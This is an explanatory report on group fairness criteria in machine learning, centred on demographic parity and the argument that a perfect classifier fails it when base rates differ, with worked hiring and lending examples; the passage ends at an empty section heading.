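# Fairness criteria that ignore labels, and why a perfect classifier can fail them

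## Classifiers, labels and base rates

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, treat different groups acceptably, and how to measure this. Most work in the field concerns group fairness criteria, each of which requires one statistic about the decisions to be equal across groups, such as women and men. The simplest criteria compare only how often each group receives the favourable decision. They ignore whether the decisions were correct, so a system that makes no mistakes can fail them. Critics consider this a serious defect, while defenders reply that the standard of correctness is itself open to doubt.

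### From features to a decision

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories, here a favourable one (written 1) and an unfavourable one (written 0). In *Fairness in KI-Systemen* ("Fairness in AI systems"), Strotherm, Müller and colleagues (2023) illustrate the parts of a classifier with a company that wants to hire software developers and has too many applications to read. The company extracts features from each application, such as final grades and years of experience. A model combines the features into a score, for instance from 0 to 100. A threshold turns the score into a decision, so that applicants above 80 count as suited and the rest as unsuited. Moving the threshold changes the decisions but not the scores, so a single model can yield many classifiers, from one that accepts everybody to one that accepts nobody.

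Some scores are formulas designed by hand. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height. Someone might use a threshold of 30 to flag a risk of diabetes. Most systems in the fairness literature instead get their scores from supervised learning. Developers collect past cases for which they already have the desired output, called the label, and an algorithm searches for a formula that reproduces the labels as often as possible. The developers then test the formula on labelled cases they kept out of training, because success on familiar cases is weak evidence about new ones.

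X stands for a person's features, Y for the label and Ŷ for the classifier's decision, which is a function of X. Nobody knows Y when the decision is made. The standard theory assumes that the decision cannot change Y, but in practice it often can. For example, a school that predicts that a student will drop out may step in and prevent it.

### What the label records

Some labels are measured outcomes. In US credit data from the Federal Reserve that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan analyse, the label depends on whether a person fell 90 days or more behind on an account, or acquired a public record item or a new collection agency account, within a certain period. Even this kind of label involves a choice, because defaults differ in how much money the lender recovers and how long the borrower has to pay, and any yes-or-no measure leaves out those differences.

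Other labels are earlier human judgements. At the software company, "suited" means recruiters hired the person and "unsuited" means they turned the person down. Strotherm and colleagues point out that such a label need not reflect any underlying truth. Research on résumé screening by large language models has the same problem. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing studies of accuracy compare a model's choices with human ratings or with lists of people employers had already hired, and that real hiring data contain no definitive ground truth.

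The label is chosen before training and determines what the model predicts. An employer may want "good" sales staff, but a learning algorithm needs something measurable, and Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how the employer might settle on sales figures. The model then predicts only sales figures. If the same process produced the labels for both the training data and the test data, high test accuracy shows that the model predicts the label well, but not how well it predicts the quality the employer had in mind. In what follows, "correct" means "equal to the label" until the labels themselves come into question.

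### A hiring example

A hypothetical employer has 200 applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. The label "suited" applies to 60 applicants in group A and 30 in group B. These shares, 60% and 30%, are the groups' base rates. A base rate depends only on the labels, so it stays the same whichever classifier the employer adopts.

Suppose now that the employer knows only one thing about each applicant, the result of a practical test, and selects everyone who passes. In group A, 60 people pass, and 54 of them are suited. In group B, 20 people pass, and 18 of them are suited. Four rates describe what happened:

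- The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. It is 60% in group A and 20% in group B.
- The true positive rate is the share of suited applicants whom the classifier selects: 54 of 60 in group A (90%) and 18 of 30 in group B (60%).
- The false positive rate is the share of unsuited applicants whom the classifier selects: 6 of 40 in group A (15%) and 2 of 70 in group B (about 3%).
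- Precision is the share of selected applicants who are suited: 54 of 60 in group A and 18 of 20 in group B, which is 90% in both.

True positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, because both count the suited people whom the employer selected. The true positive rate divides that count by the number of suited people, and precision divides it by the number of selected people. A suited applicant has reason to care about the true positive rate, since it is their chance of being selected. The employer cares more about precision, which indicates how far to trust a "yes". The error rates are the false positive rate (here 10%) and the false negative rate, which is the share of suited applicants whom the classifier rejects (here 40%).

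The meaning of "positive" varies in the literature. In hiring, it is the outcome that people want, so a false positive benefits the candidate. Work on loan default or crime usually uses the word for the bad outcome, and a false positive then harms the person.

### Separation and sufficiency

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan sort the dozens of published group criteria into three families, two of which use the label. In the formulas below, A is the sensitive attribute, which records group membership, and a and b are any two of its values.

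Separation requires that

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Equalized odds requires that, among people with the same label, the chance of a favourable decision is the same in every group. For yes-or-no decisions, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the criterion.

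Sufficiency requires that

P(Y=1 | Ŷ=ŷ, A=a) = P(Y=1 | Ŷ=ŷ, A=b), for ŷ = 0 and ŷ = 1.

This definition requires that, among people who received the same decision, the share with a positive label is the same in every group. It also applies to scores, where it is close to what statisticians call calibration. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) explains that a group-calibrated score can be read as a probability in each group: of the people who score 0.7, 70% have a positive label, whichever group they belong to. The equality between groups can fail when a threshold converts the scores into "yes" or "no" decisions.

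The practical test satisfies sufficiency because, in both groups, 90% of applicants who pass are suited and 15% of those who fail are suited (6 of 40 in group A and 12 of 80 in group B). It violates separation because a suited applicant has a 90% chance of selection in group A but a 60% chance in group B.

Suppose the employer replaces the test with an interview that selects 80% of suited applicants and 10% of unsuited ones in every group. Separation holds because these rates are equal across groups, but precision now differs between groups.

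| Classifier | Group | Selected | Suited among them | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical test | A | 60 | 54 | 90% | 15% | 90% |
| Practical test | B | 20 | 18 | 60% | 3% | 90% |
| Interview | A | 52 | 48 | 80% | 10% | 92% |
| Interview | B | 31 | 24 | 80% | 10% | 77% |

The cause is the base rate. Group B has more unsuited applicants, so the same 10% error lets in seven of them instead of four, and they join a smaller number of suited people. With p for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, the general relation is

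precision = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use this relation to prove that when base rates differ, a classifier that makes any false positives cannot satisfy both separation and sufficiency.

The best-known public dispute over algorithmic fairness concerned COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk that a US defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool put Black people in the higher-risk class at nearly twice the rate of white people. The developer answered that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) explains that these statements can both be true when the groups have different base rates.

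The rest of this report is about the third family, independence. Its formula does not include Y, and it compares only selection rates, which are 60% and 20% for the test and 52% and 31% for the interview.

### The perfect classifier and the best obtainable one

A perfect classifier's decision equals the label for every person, Ŷ = Y. In the example, it selects the 60 suited applicants in group A, the 30 in group B and nobody else. Its true positive rate and precision are 100% in both groups and its false positive rate is zero, so it satisfies both separation and sufficiency whatever the base rates are. The impossibility proof does not apply to it because it makes no false positives. Grazioso and colleagues call a criterion "conservative" if every perfect classifier satisfies it.

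Employers do not have perfect classifiers and must decide from features, which limit how accurate any rule can be. Across both groups, 80 applicants pass the practical test, of whom 72 are suited and 8 are not. If the employer knows only the test result, no rule can separate the 72 from the 8. The most accurate rule based on the test alone is to select everyone who passes and reject everyone who fails, because most who pass are suited and most who fail are not. This rule makes 26 errors in 200 decisions, selecting 8 unsuited people and rejecting 18 suited people.

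The general version of this rule selects a person with features x whenever P(Y=1 | X=x) is greater than 1/2. It minimises the number of errors, which is the right aim if both kinds of error are equally bad, but often they aren't. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a lender that loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. Lending is then profitable on average only if the chance of repayment is above 6/7, or about 86%. Under either rule, the best obtainable classifier is guaranteed to be perfect only if the features determine every label, so that P(Y=1 | X=x) is 0 or 1 for everyone.

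Predictions about people's lives can be very far from perfect. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used survey data on 2,121 US families, collected between a child's birth and age nine, to predict 484 facts about the child and those around them at age 15. They trained up to 15,160 models for each fact and measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing the average every time. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen models did no better than guessing the average. The most predictable outcome, whether the child's main caregiver was married to the other biological parent, reached 0.63. The sample was small for machine learning, the outcomes were measured six years after the last data used to predict them, and the methods were off-the-shelf. Newer models might do better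 on the same survey, but they would have to improve greatly to bring the typical outcome near 1.

The best obtainable classifier also depends on what information is available. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) argue that the part of prediction error textbooks call irreducible is irreducible only relative to the information at hand. New features can shrink it, and so can better measurement of the old ones. Some randomness may still remain, but in their view nobody can know how much. If the employer adds the interview to the practical test, the best obtainable classifier may change, but the perfect classifier will not, because it is defined only by the labels.

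Working systems can perform worse than the best obtainable rule. Castleman and colleagues generated pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the relevant qualifications of the other and some more. The text alone was therefore enough to identify the better candidate every time. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model that Anthropic released in 2025, chose the better candidate in 96% of the pairs on average.

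Uncertainty also affects the groups unequally. In the hiring example, the rate of positive labels differs by 30 percentage points between group A and group B, while the selection rate of the best classifier based on the practical test differs by 40. Hardt, Price and Srebro describe the same effect in general, saying roughly that the best available score is more strongly correlated with group membership than the label is. They see an advantage of equalized odds in that it shifts the burden of this uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to pay for a better model.

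## Demographic parity and the related criteria that ignore labels

Demographic parity requires every group to have the same selection rate:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=b), for all groups a and b.

Equal selection rates imply equal rejection rates, because the two add up to 100% in each group. Both the practical test and the interview violate the criterion. An auditor can find this out from only a list of decisions and group memberships, without waiting to see who does well in the job.

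The criterion has many names. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists statistical parity, equal acceptance rate, group fairness and benchmarking. The same paper proves that demographic parity amounts to proportional representation among the people selected. Suppose that N₁ people from one group and N₀ from another are up for a decision, and that their selection rates are q₁ and q₀. The first group's share of the selected people is

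q₁N₁ / (q₁N₁ + q₀N₀).

If q₁ = q₀, the rates cancel and leave N₁ / (N₁ + N₀), the group's share of the pool. In the hiring example, group A makes up half of the applicants but 75% of those who pass the test (60 of 80). The pool contains only the people the classifier judges, so an employer whose applicants are 90% men satisfies demographic parity if 90% of the people it hires are men.

### Scores and thresholds

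Independence, the general form of demographic parity, also applies to a score R before anyone sets a threshold. It requires the score to have the same distribution in every group. For every value r,

P(R ≤ r | A=a) = P(R ≤ r | A=b).

Statisticians write this as R ⊥ A. For a yes-or-no decision, independence and demographic parity are the same condition.

An equivalent definition uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

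I(A;R) = H(A) + H(R) − H(A,R).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Independence holds exactly when the mutual information I(A;R) is 0. For the practical test, the entropy is 1 bit for an applicant's group, 0.97 bits for the decision and 1.85 bits for the two together, so the mutual information is about 0.12 bits. For the interview, it is about 0.03 bits. Without further information, a guess at a random applicant's group is right half the time. If the applicant is known to have passed the practical test, guessing "group A" is right 75% of the time.

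If a score satisfies independence, any threshold common to all groups gives equal selection rates. A classifier that selects everyone above t has the selection rate P(R > t | A=a) = 1 − P(R ≤ t | A=a) in group a, and independence makes this rate the same for every group. Conversely, if every common threshold gives equal selection rates, the score has the same distribution in every group.

Equal selection rates at one threshold don't guarantee equal rates at another. Suppose everyone in group A scores 50, while half of group B scores 20 and the other half 80. A threshold of 10 selects everyone in both groups, but a threshold of 60 selects half of group B and nobody from group A. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) mentions a weaker requirement, that only the average score, and possibly its variance, be equal across groups.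 Both groups here average 50, so they meet the requirement for equal averages even though their selection rates differ at a threshold of 60.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that decisions based on a score that satisfies independence can violate it if the threshold differs between groups. Suppose a score is independent of group, with 30% of each group scoring above 70 and 10% scoring above 90. A common threshold of 70 selects 30% of each group. If an employer uses 70 for group A and 90 for group B, the selection rates are 30% and 10%. An employer can also choose separate thresholds to get equal selection rates from a score that violates independence. Auditing the scores alone is therefore not enough unless everyone faces the same threshold.

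### Differences and ratios

Selection rates are rarely exactly equal in practice, so auditors measure the gap between them as a difference or a ratio. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give a relaxed version of demographic parity for each measure, with a tolerance ε. The difference may be at most ε, or the ratio must be at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, the ratio version corresponds to the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment practice.

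| Selection rates | Difference | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 20% (practical test) | 40 points | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 52% and 31% (interview) | 21 points | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2% and 1% | 1 point | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 90% and 75% | 15 points | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 95% and 90% | 5 points | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The difference between two groups' selection rates and the ratio of those rates can lead to opposite conclusions. An auditor who tolerates a difference of 10 percentage points would accept rates of 2% and 1% but object to rates of 90% and 75%. An auditor who applies the four-fifths rule would reject the first pair and accept the second. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes when few people are selected. With 100 people in each group, one more selection in the group with the lower rate would turn 2% and 1% into equal rates.

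The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Selection rates of 95% and 90% have a ratio of 0.95, which looks close to equal, but the corresponding rejection rates of 5% and 10% have a ratio of 0.5. The difference is five percentage points either way, because (1 − p) − (1 − q) = q − p for any selection rates p and q. Members of the worse-off group are about 5% less likely to be selected and twice as likely to be rejected. The rejection ratio seems more relevant where rejection is rare and serious, for example when an agency withdraws a benefit that nearly everyone keeps.

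The ratio of two groups' selection rates depends on which group's rate is the numerator. Strotherm and colleagues describe a measure called disparate impact, named after a concept in US law, which divides the protected group's selection rate by that of everyone else. If the protected group's rate is 60% and the other rate is 40%, the ratio is 1.5, which passes a test of "at least 0.8". Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives 0.67, which fails the same test.

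### Equal numbers instead of equal rates

Equal selection parity requires the same number of favourable decisions in each group, for example 20 each. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024) presented this criterion to survey participants as "Equal Number", with the explanation that it uses neither the total number of candidates nor the number of qualified ones.

Selecting equal numbers from each group gives equal selection rates when the groups are the same size, as in the hiring example. Suppose instead that 150 applicants come from group A and 50 from group B, and the employer wants to hire 60 people. Equal selection parity requires 30 from each group, so the selection rates are 20% for group A and 60% for group B. Demographic parity requires 45 from group A and 15 from group B, which is 30% of each.

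*Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) places equal selection parity in the independence family. The criterion belongs there in that it ignores labels, but it conflicts with statistical independence whenever the groups differ in size, because selecting equal numbers from each group then produces different selection rates.

### From test fairness to machine learning

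Criteria of this kind are older than machine learning. In the 1960s, a new US civil rights law led people to ask whether hiring and educational tests discriminated on grounds it prohibited. Hutchinson and Mitchell describe the research that followed in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018). Between 1966 and 1976, testing researchers developed formal criteria for comparing groups, realised that some were incompatible with each other, and were criticised for trying to define fairness in numbers at all. Hutchinson and Mitchell see striking parallels with machine learning research since 2011.

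*The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection* (Flaugher, 1973) compared four models of fair selection, named after Cleary, Cole, Thorndike and Darlington. Some early criteria used people's later performance as the label. Cleary's criterion holds if knowing a person's group does not improve a linear prediction of performance from the test score. Thorndike's requires each group's selection rate to equal its success rate, which in the hiring example means selecting 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

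Richard Darlington's 1971 paper contains the forerunner of demographic parity. It expresses four fairness criteria as correlations, one of which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan classify as a relaxed form of independence. This criterion is weaker than independence because two variables can have zero correlation and still be related non-linearly. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, zero correlation means equal selection rates, so the two criteria are equivalent. Darlington also used a diagram to argue that the four criteria are incompatible except in degenerate cases.

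Computer scientists later rediscovered these ideas. In 2009, Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy published a method for building classifiers under an independence constraint, and Calders and Verwer published related work in 2010. The difference between two groups' selection rates is still called the Calders–Verwer score.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues soon objected to independence as a definition of fairness, in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). They granted that statistical parity has the clear advantage of neutralising redundant encodings, which are features that reveal a person's group even after developers have deleted the group itself from the data. But they argued that a decision maker can satisfy statistical parity and still be blatantly unfair to individuals.

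Researchers kept studying independence anyway. In 2013, Zemel and colleagues used mutual information to transform data before training, and in 2015, Feldman and colleagues connected a relaxed version of demographic parity to disparate impact law. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan suggest that one reason the criterion is popular is that it is often the easiest to work with mathematically and algorithmically.

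Their three-family scheme sorts a long list of named criteria only by which variables must be independent of each other, and under what condition. Their dictionary of criteria has 19 entries, five of them in the independence family. Three of the five are different names for independence itself. The other two are Darlington's criterion and conditional statistical parity, which compares selection rates only among people who share some legitimate factor, such as education.

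### More than two groups

When there are several groups, auditors usually report the gap between the highest and lowest selection rates, or the lowest rate divided by the highest. The online tutorial *Group Fairness Metrics* calculates both for a model trained on invented hiring data. The model selects 22.6% of men, 14.9% of women and 10.8% of non-binary applicants, so the gap is 12 percentage points and the ratio is 0.48. Both figures compare men with non-binary applicants and leave out women, whose selection rate is 0.66 times that of men.

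The lowest rate is also the least certain, because it comes from only 102 non-binary applicants, of whom the model selected 11. Five more selections would have put their rate above the women's. Auditors face this problem more often when they combine attributes, for example by treating each pairing of sex and ethnicity as a separate group, because each additional attribute makes the groups smaller. They still have good reason to combine them, since equal rates by sex and by ethnicity do not guarantee equal rates for every pairing.

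### More than two outcomes

Many decisions have more than two possible outcomes. A bank might offer applicants a small, standard or premium loan. Demographic parity then requires

P(Ŷ=k | A=a) = P(Ŷ=k | A=b), for every outcome k and all groups a and b.

Grazioso and colleagues take this formula from earlier work and measure violations by the largest gap between any two groups on any outcome. Suppose group A's loans are 40% small, 45% standard and 15% premium, and group B's are 40% small, 25% standard and 35% premium. The largest gap is 20 percentage points, but it disappears if an auditor merges standard and premium loans into one category to use a yes-or-no measure.

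To find out how much such mergers matter, Grazioso and colleagues trained random forests, models that combine many decision trees, on two datasets. They divided people in US census data into three classes: low income with less education, low income with more education, and high income. The other dataset recorded whether university students had dropped out, were still enrolled or had graduated. The researchers compared the three-class measure with two shortcuts. One merges two of the classes in the trained model's outputs, and the other merges them in the labels and trains a new yes-or-no model. The table gives the demographic parity gaps between women and men.

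| Dataset | Class compared with the rest | Three-class gap | Outputs merged | Labels merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Low income, less education | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Census | Low income, more education | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Census | High income | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Students | Dropped out | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Students | Still enrolled | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Students | Graduated | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

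An auditor who looked only at the class "low income, less education" would have found a gap of 5 points or less, while another class had a gap of 32 points. Across all the fairness criteria tested, shortcuts like this understated the three-class gap by more than 0.4 in the worst case. They sometimes overstated it, by up to 0.16 for a criterion that compares accuracy. Adding synthetic examples of the rarer classes and groups to the student data did not solve the problem.

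For demographic parity, part of this result follows from the definition. The three-class gap is the largest of the single-class gaps, so merging a model's outputs can never increase the gap on the same test data. An auditor can recover the three-class gap by comparing each class with the rest and keeping the largest gap, but choosing one class in advance risks understating it.

The largest gap also has weaknesses. When Grazioso and colleagues grouped students by both gender and international status, the three-class gap was 0.48, although no single class had a gap above 0.41 in the same model's outputs. This can happen because they averaged the largest gap from each of ten test samples. International men made up 0.68% of the students, so each sample contained very few of them, and chance alone could produce a large gap. The measure also does not reflect whether one outcome is better than another.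 Moving 10% of a group from standard loans to small ones changes it as much as moving them to premium loans.

Having more than two classes also changes how independence relates to separation. With yes-or-no labels, separation makes a group's selection rate equal to

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p,

where p is the group's base rate. For the interview, this gives 10% + 70% × 0.6 = 52% in group A and 10% + 70% × 0.3 = 31% in group B. When base rates differ, the selection rates can be equal only if TPR = FPR, in which case the decisions are unrelated to the labels.

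Grazioso and colleagues prove that a classifier with three or more classes can satisfy both independence and separation and still be informative. Let M be the matrix of probabilities P(Ŷ=j | Y=y), and for each group let Δ be the vector of differences between the group's share of each label and the overall share. If separation holds, independence also holds exactly when MΔ = 0 for every group.

For example, suppose half of the students in each group graduate. In group A, 40% drop out and 10% are still enrolled, while in group B, 10% drop out and 40% are still enrolled. In both groups, a model predicts "graduated" for 80% of graduates and 20% of everyone else, and "dropped out" for the remaining students. It satisfies separation because these rates are the same in both groups, and independence because it predicts "graduated" for half of each group. The groups differ only in the split between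 dropouts and enrolled students, which the model does not distinguish. Grazioso and colleagues expect such a match to be extremely rare in real data.

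## The perfect classifier that fails demographic parity

The best-known objection to demographic parity rests on one line of algebra. A perfect classifier gives every person a decision equal to their label (Ŷ = Y), so in any group a

P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) = P(Y=1 | A=a).

The left side is the group's selection rate and the right side is its base rate. A perfect classifier therefore satisfies demographic parity exactly when every group has the same base rate. Likewise, with more than two possible outcomes, the share of a group that receives outcome k equals the share whose label is k, so parity holds only if the labels have the same distribution in every group.

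In the hiring example, the perfect classifier gives these results:

| Group | Selected | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 30 of 100 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The selection rates differ by 0.30 and their ratio is 0.5, although the classifier makes no mistakes. The employer could equalize the rates only by rejecting suited people, selecting unsuited people, or both.

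### Tolerances, small samples and equal numbers

An auditor who tolerates some difference between groups will accept a perfect classifier if the base rates are close enough. If selection rates may differ by at most ε, the perfect classifier fails when the base rates differ by more than ε. Under the four-fifths rule, it fails when the lowest base rate is less than 80% of the highest. For example, if 60% of group A are suited, it passes only if at least 48% of group B are.

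A perfect classifier can also fail by chance. Suppose every applicant has a 50% chance of being suited, regardless of group, and ten people apply from each group. The two groups will contain the same number of suited applicants only 18% of the time, so the perfect classifier will usually violate exact demographic parity. It will fail the four-fifths rule about 56% of the time. With 1,000 applicants from each group, it would almost never fail that rule.

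A perfect classifier can fail equal selection parity, which requires the same number of selections from each group, even when base rates are equal. Suppose 150 people apply from group A and 50 from group B, and 40% of each group are suited. The perfect classifier selects 60 people from group A and 20 from group B, so it satisfies demographic parity but fails equal selection parity. A perfect classifier satisfies equal selection parity only if the groups contain equal numbers of suited people.

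### How accuracy changes the selection gap

Nobody has a perfect classifier for hiring or lending, but imperfect classifiers can fail demographic parity for the same reason. For those that satisfy separation, a short formula gives the gap in selection rates between groups.

Under separation, a group with base rate p has the selection rate q = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p, with the same TPR and FPR in every group. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives

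q_a − q_b = (TPR − FPR) × (p_a − p_b).

The selection gap is the base-rate gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, the difference between a suited and an unsuited applicant's chance of selection. In the hiring example, the interview's selection gap is 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21, or 21 percentage points. The next table compares the interview with three other classifiers that satisfy separation, including a lottery that ignores the applications.

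| Classifier | TPR | FPR | Selection rate, group A | Selection rate, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Interview | 80% | 10% | 52% | 31% | 21 points |
| Better interview | 95% | 5% | 59% | 32% | 27 points |
| Perfect classifier | 100% | 0% | 60% | 30% | 30 points |

No classifier that satisfies separation has a larger selection gap than the perfect one. If an employer makes the interview more accurate while keeping its error rates equal across groups, the selection rates will usually move further from demographic parity.

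The practical test has an even larger gap, 40 points, because it satisfies sufficiency instead of separation. Let v be the share of suited people among those who pass the test and w the share among those who fail, both of which are the same in every group. Each group's base rate is then v × q + w × (1 − q), and subtraction gives

p_a − p_b = (v − w) × (q_a − q_b).

For the practical test, v is 90% and w is 15%, so the base-rate gap is (0.90 − 0.15) × 0.40 = 0.30. Since v − w cannot exceed 1, a classifier that satisfies sufficiency has a selection gap at least as large as the base-rate gap. A better test that still satisfied sufficiency could narrow the selection gap from 40 percentage points towards 30, but no further. Greater accuracy can therefore widen or narrow the selection gap, depending on which criterion the classifier satisfies, but in both cases the selection gap approaches the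 base-rate gap.

### Why independence conflicts with separation

If a classifier satisfies both separation and demographic parity, its selection gap is zero, so either the groups have equal base rates or TPR = FPR. In the second case, the classifier is no more useful to the employer than drawing lots, or selecting everybody or nobody.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak prove this result in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* and illustrate it with a hypothetical bank. The bank has too many mortgage applications to investigate them all, so it uses a classifier to choose among them based on whether the applicant seems likely to repay on time. Its test data contain 6,000 experienced workers, of whom 2,000 repaid on time (a base rate of 33%), and 2,000 young workers, of whom 200 did (10%). The table shows four possible classifiers from the example, followed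 by the perfect one. Each cell gives the figure for experienced workers first, then the figure for young workers.

| Classifier | True positive rates | False positive rates | Selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| B | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% |
| C | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% |
| D | 45%, 80% | 30%, 30% | 35%, 35% |
| Perfect | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 33%, 10% |

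Classifier A satisfies both criteria, but it selects 30% of applicants whether or not they would repay. Classifier B is informative and satisfies separation, so it has a selection gap of 0.4 × 0.233, or about 9 points. Classifiers C and D each select the two groups at equal rates but have unequal error rates across them. Under C, a young worker who would not repay on time is more than twice as likely to be selected as an experienced worker who would not. Under D, an experienced worker who would repay has a 45% chance of being selected, compared with 80% for a young worker who would.

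A graph makes the conflict easier to see. Put the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. If a group has base rate p and the bank selects a share q of it, the possible combinations of the two rates lie on the line

TPR = (1 − 1/p) × FPR + q/p.

With q at 30%, the line for experienced workers has a slope of −2 and the line for young workers a slope of −9. Separation requires both groups to be at the same point, and the lines cross only where TPR and FPR are both 30%, which is classifier A. More generally, the lines for two groups with different base rates cross where TPR = FPR = q. The perfect classifier is at the top left corner, where TPR = 1 and FPR = 0. A group's line passes through that corner only if q = p, so a single selection rate cannot put two groups with different base rates there.

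Auditors can therefore infer little about differences in error rates from a selection gap alone. Classifier B has equal error rates despite a selection gap, while classifier C has unequal error rates without one. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak recommend looking for a difference in base rates before interpreting a comparison of selection rates. Auditors most often rely on demographic parity when they have no labels, which makes this check difficult because they would have to estimate the base rates from other evidence.

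Whether a classifier satisfies demographic parity also depends on who applies. If 45% of the applicants in both groups were suited, the interview in the hiring example would satisfy parity with the same questions and the same error rates. A developer therefore cannot show in advance that such a classifier will satisfy parity wherever an employer uses it.

Independence also conflicts with sufficiency when base rates differ, and here even an uninformative classifier cannot satisfy both. Under sufficiency, the proportion of suited people is the same in both groups among those selected (v) and among those rejected (w). The base-rate gap therefore equals (v − w) times the selection gap, so equal selection rates imply equal base rates. A lottery selects from both groups at the same rate but violates sufficiency. In the hiring example, 60% of the winners from group A would be suited, but only 30%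 of those from group B.

### How the objection developed

*Fairness Through Awareness* criticizes demographic parity with three main examples, such as a decision maker who deliberately picks unqualified members of a group. These examples show that equal selection rates are not sufficient for fairness, whereas the perfect classifier is supposed to show that they are not necessary.

The same paper comes closer to the later objection when it discusses affirmative action. A lender has two loan advertisements and wants to show the one with better terms to people with high credit scores. Suppose everyone in a minority group has a low score, while the majority includes people with high and low scores. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues require similar treatment for people who are similar for the purpose of the decision, so majority members with low scores must have the same chance of seeing the better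 advertisement as minority members. Demographic parity requires the minority's chance to equal the majority's average chance. Both conditions can hold only if majority members with high scores also have that same chance. The lender must then ignore credit scores and give everyone an equal chance, as in the lottery.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues left open the option of seeking parity in such a case, and they proposed a method that guarantees it. The method relaxes the requirement of similar treatment between the groups but keeps it within each group.

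Hardt, Price and Srebro stated the objection in its familiar form five years later, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They described demographic parity as seriously flawed in two ways and credited both criticisms to the earlier paper. First, it allows a decision maker to accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another. Second, it can make a classifier much less useful. If loan default is correlated with group membership, demographic parity rules out the ideal predictor Ŷ = Y, which "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome". The passage is mainly about lost usefulness, and this remark is its only argument that the ideal predictor is fair.

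Hardt, Price and Srebro offered equalized odds as an alternative because the perfect classifier always satisfies it. They also proposed equal opportunity, a weaker criterion that requires only equal true positive rates, so the perfect classifier satisfies it too. They argued that equalized odds aligns fairness with accuracy, because it becomes easier to satisfy as predictions become more accurate.

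The counterexample then became a standard part of explanations of the two criteria. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) presents it as the motivation for equalized odds. Course slides from the University of Toronto state that demographic parity rules out the perfect classifier when base rates differ, and add that Y=1 is the correct answer.

In several surveys, the case against demographic parity depends on whether the labels can be trusted. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that changing perfect predictions to satisfy parity loses utility when base rates differ, but recommends parity when flawed or biased measurement makes the label untrustworthy. Pessach and Shmueli (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, say a disadvantage of demographic parity is that a fully accurate classifier may count as unfair when base rates differ significantly. A small difference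 can fall within the tolerance their definition allows. They add that equalized odds assumes the base rates are representative and do not result from a biased process.

Strotherm and colleagues, citing Pessach and Shmueli, call the problem the main drawback of criteria that ignore labels. They are careful to describe the classifier that can fail as one that always produces the desired output "according to the label". Grazioso and colleagues treat the failure more as a property of independence than as a defect. They call independence "non-conservative" because enforcing it often means changing the existing distribution of outcomes, and they warn that conservative criteria can perpetuate bias in the labels.

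The current version of the textbook chapter *Classification*, which Hardt wrote with Barocas and Narayanan, gives a different example of the limitations of independence. A company hires at the same rate from two groups, but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other, so the second group later appears to perform worse. They compare this with the "glass cliff", the tendency of struggling firms to appoint women and people of colour as chief executives and then replace them with white men when the firm does badly.

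The chapter brings in the label afterwards to introduce separation. It describes the label as giving "a sense of merit" and says a decision maker might argue that differences in the label justify accepting more people from one group. The counterexample uses similar reasoning, but the chapter attributes this argument to the decision maker and does not endorse it.

### The objection as an argument

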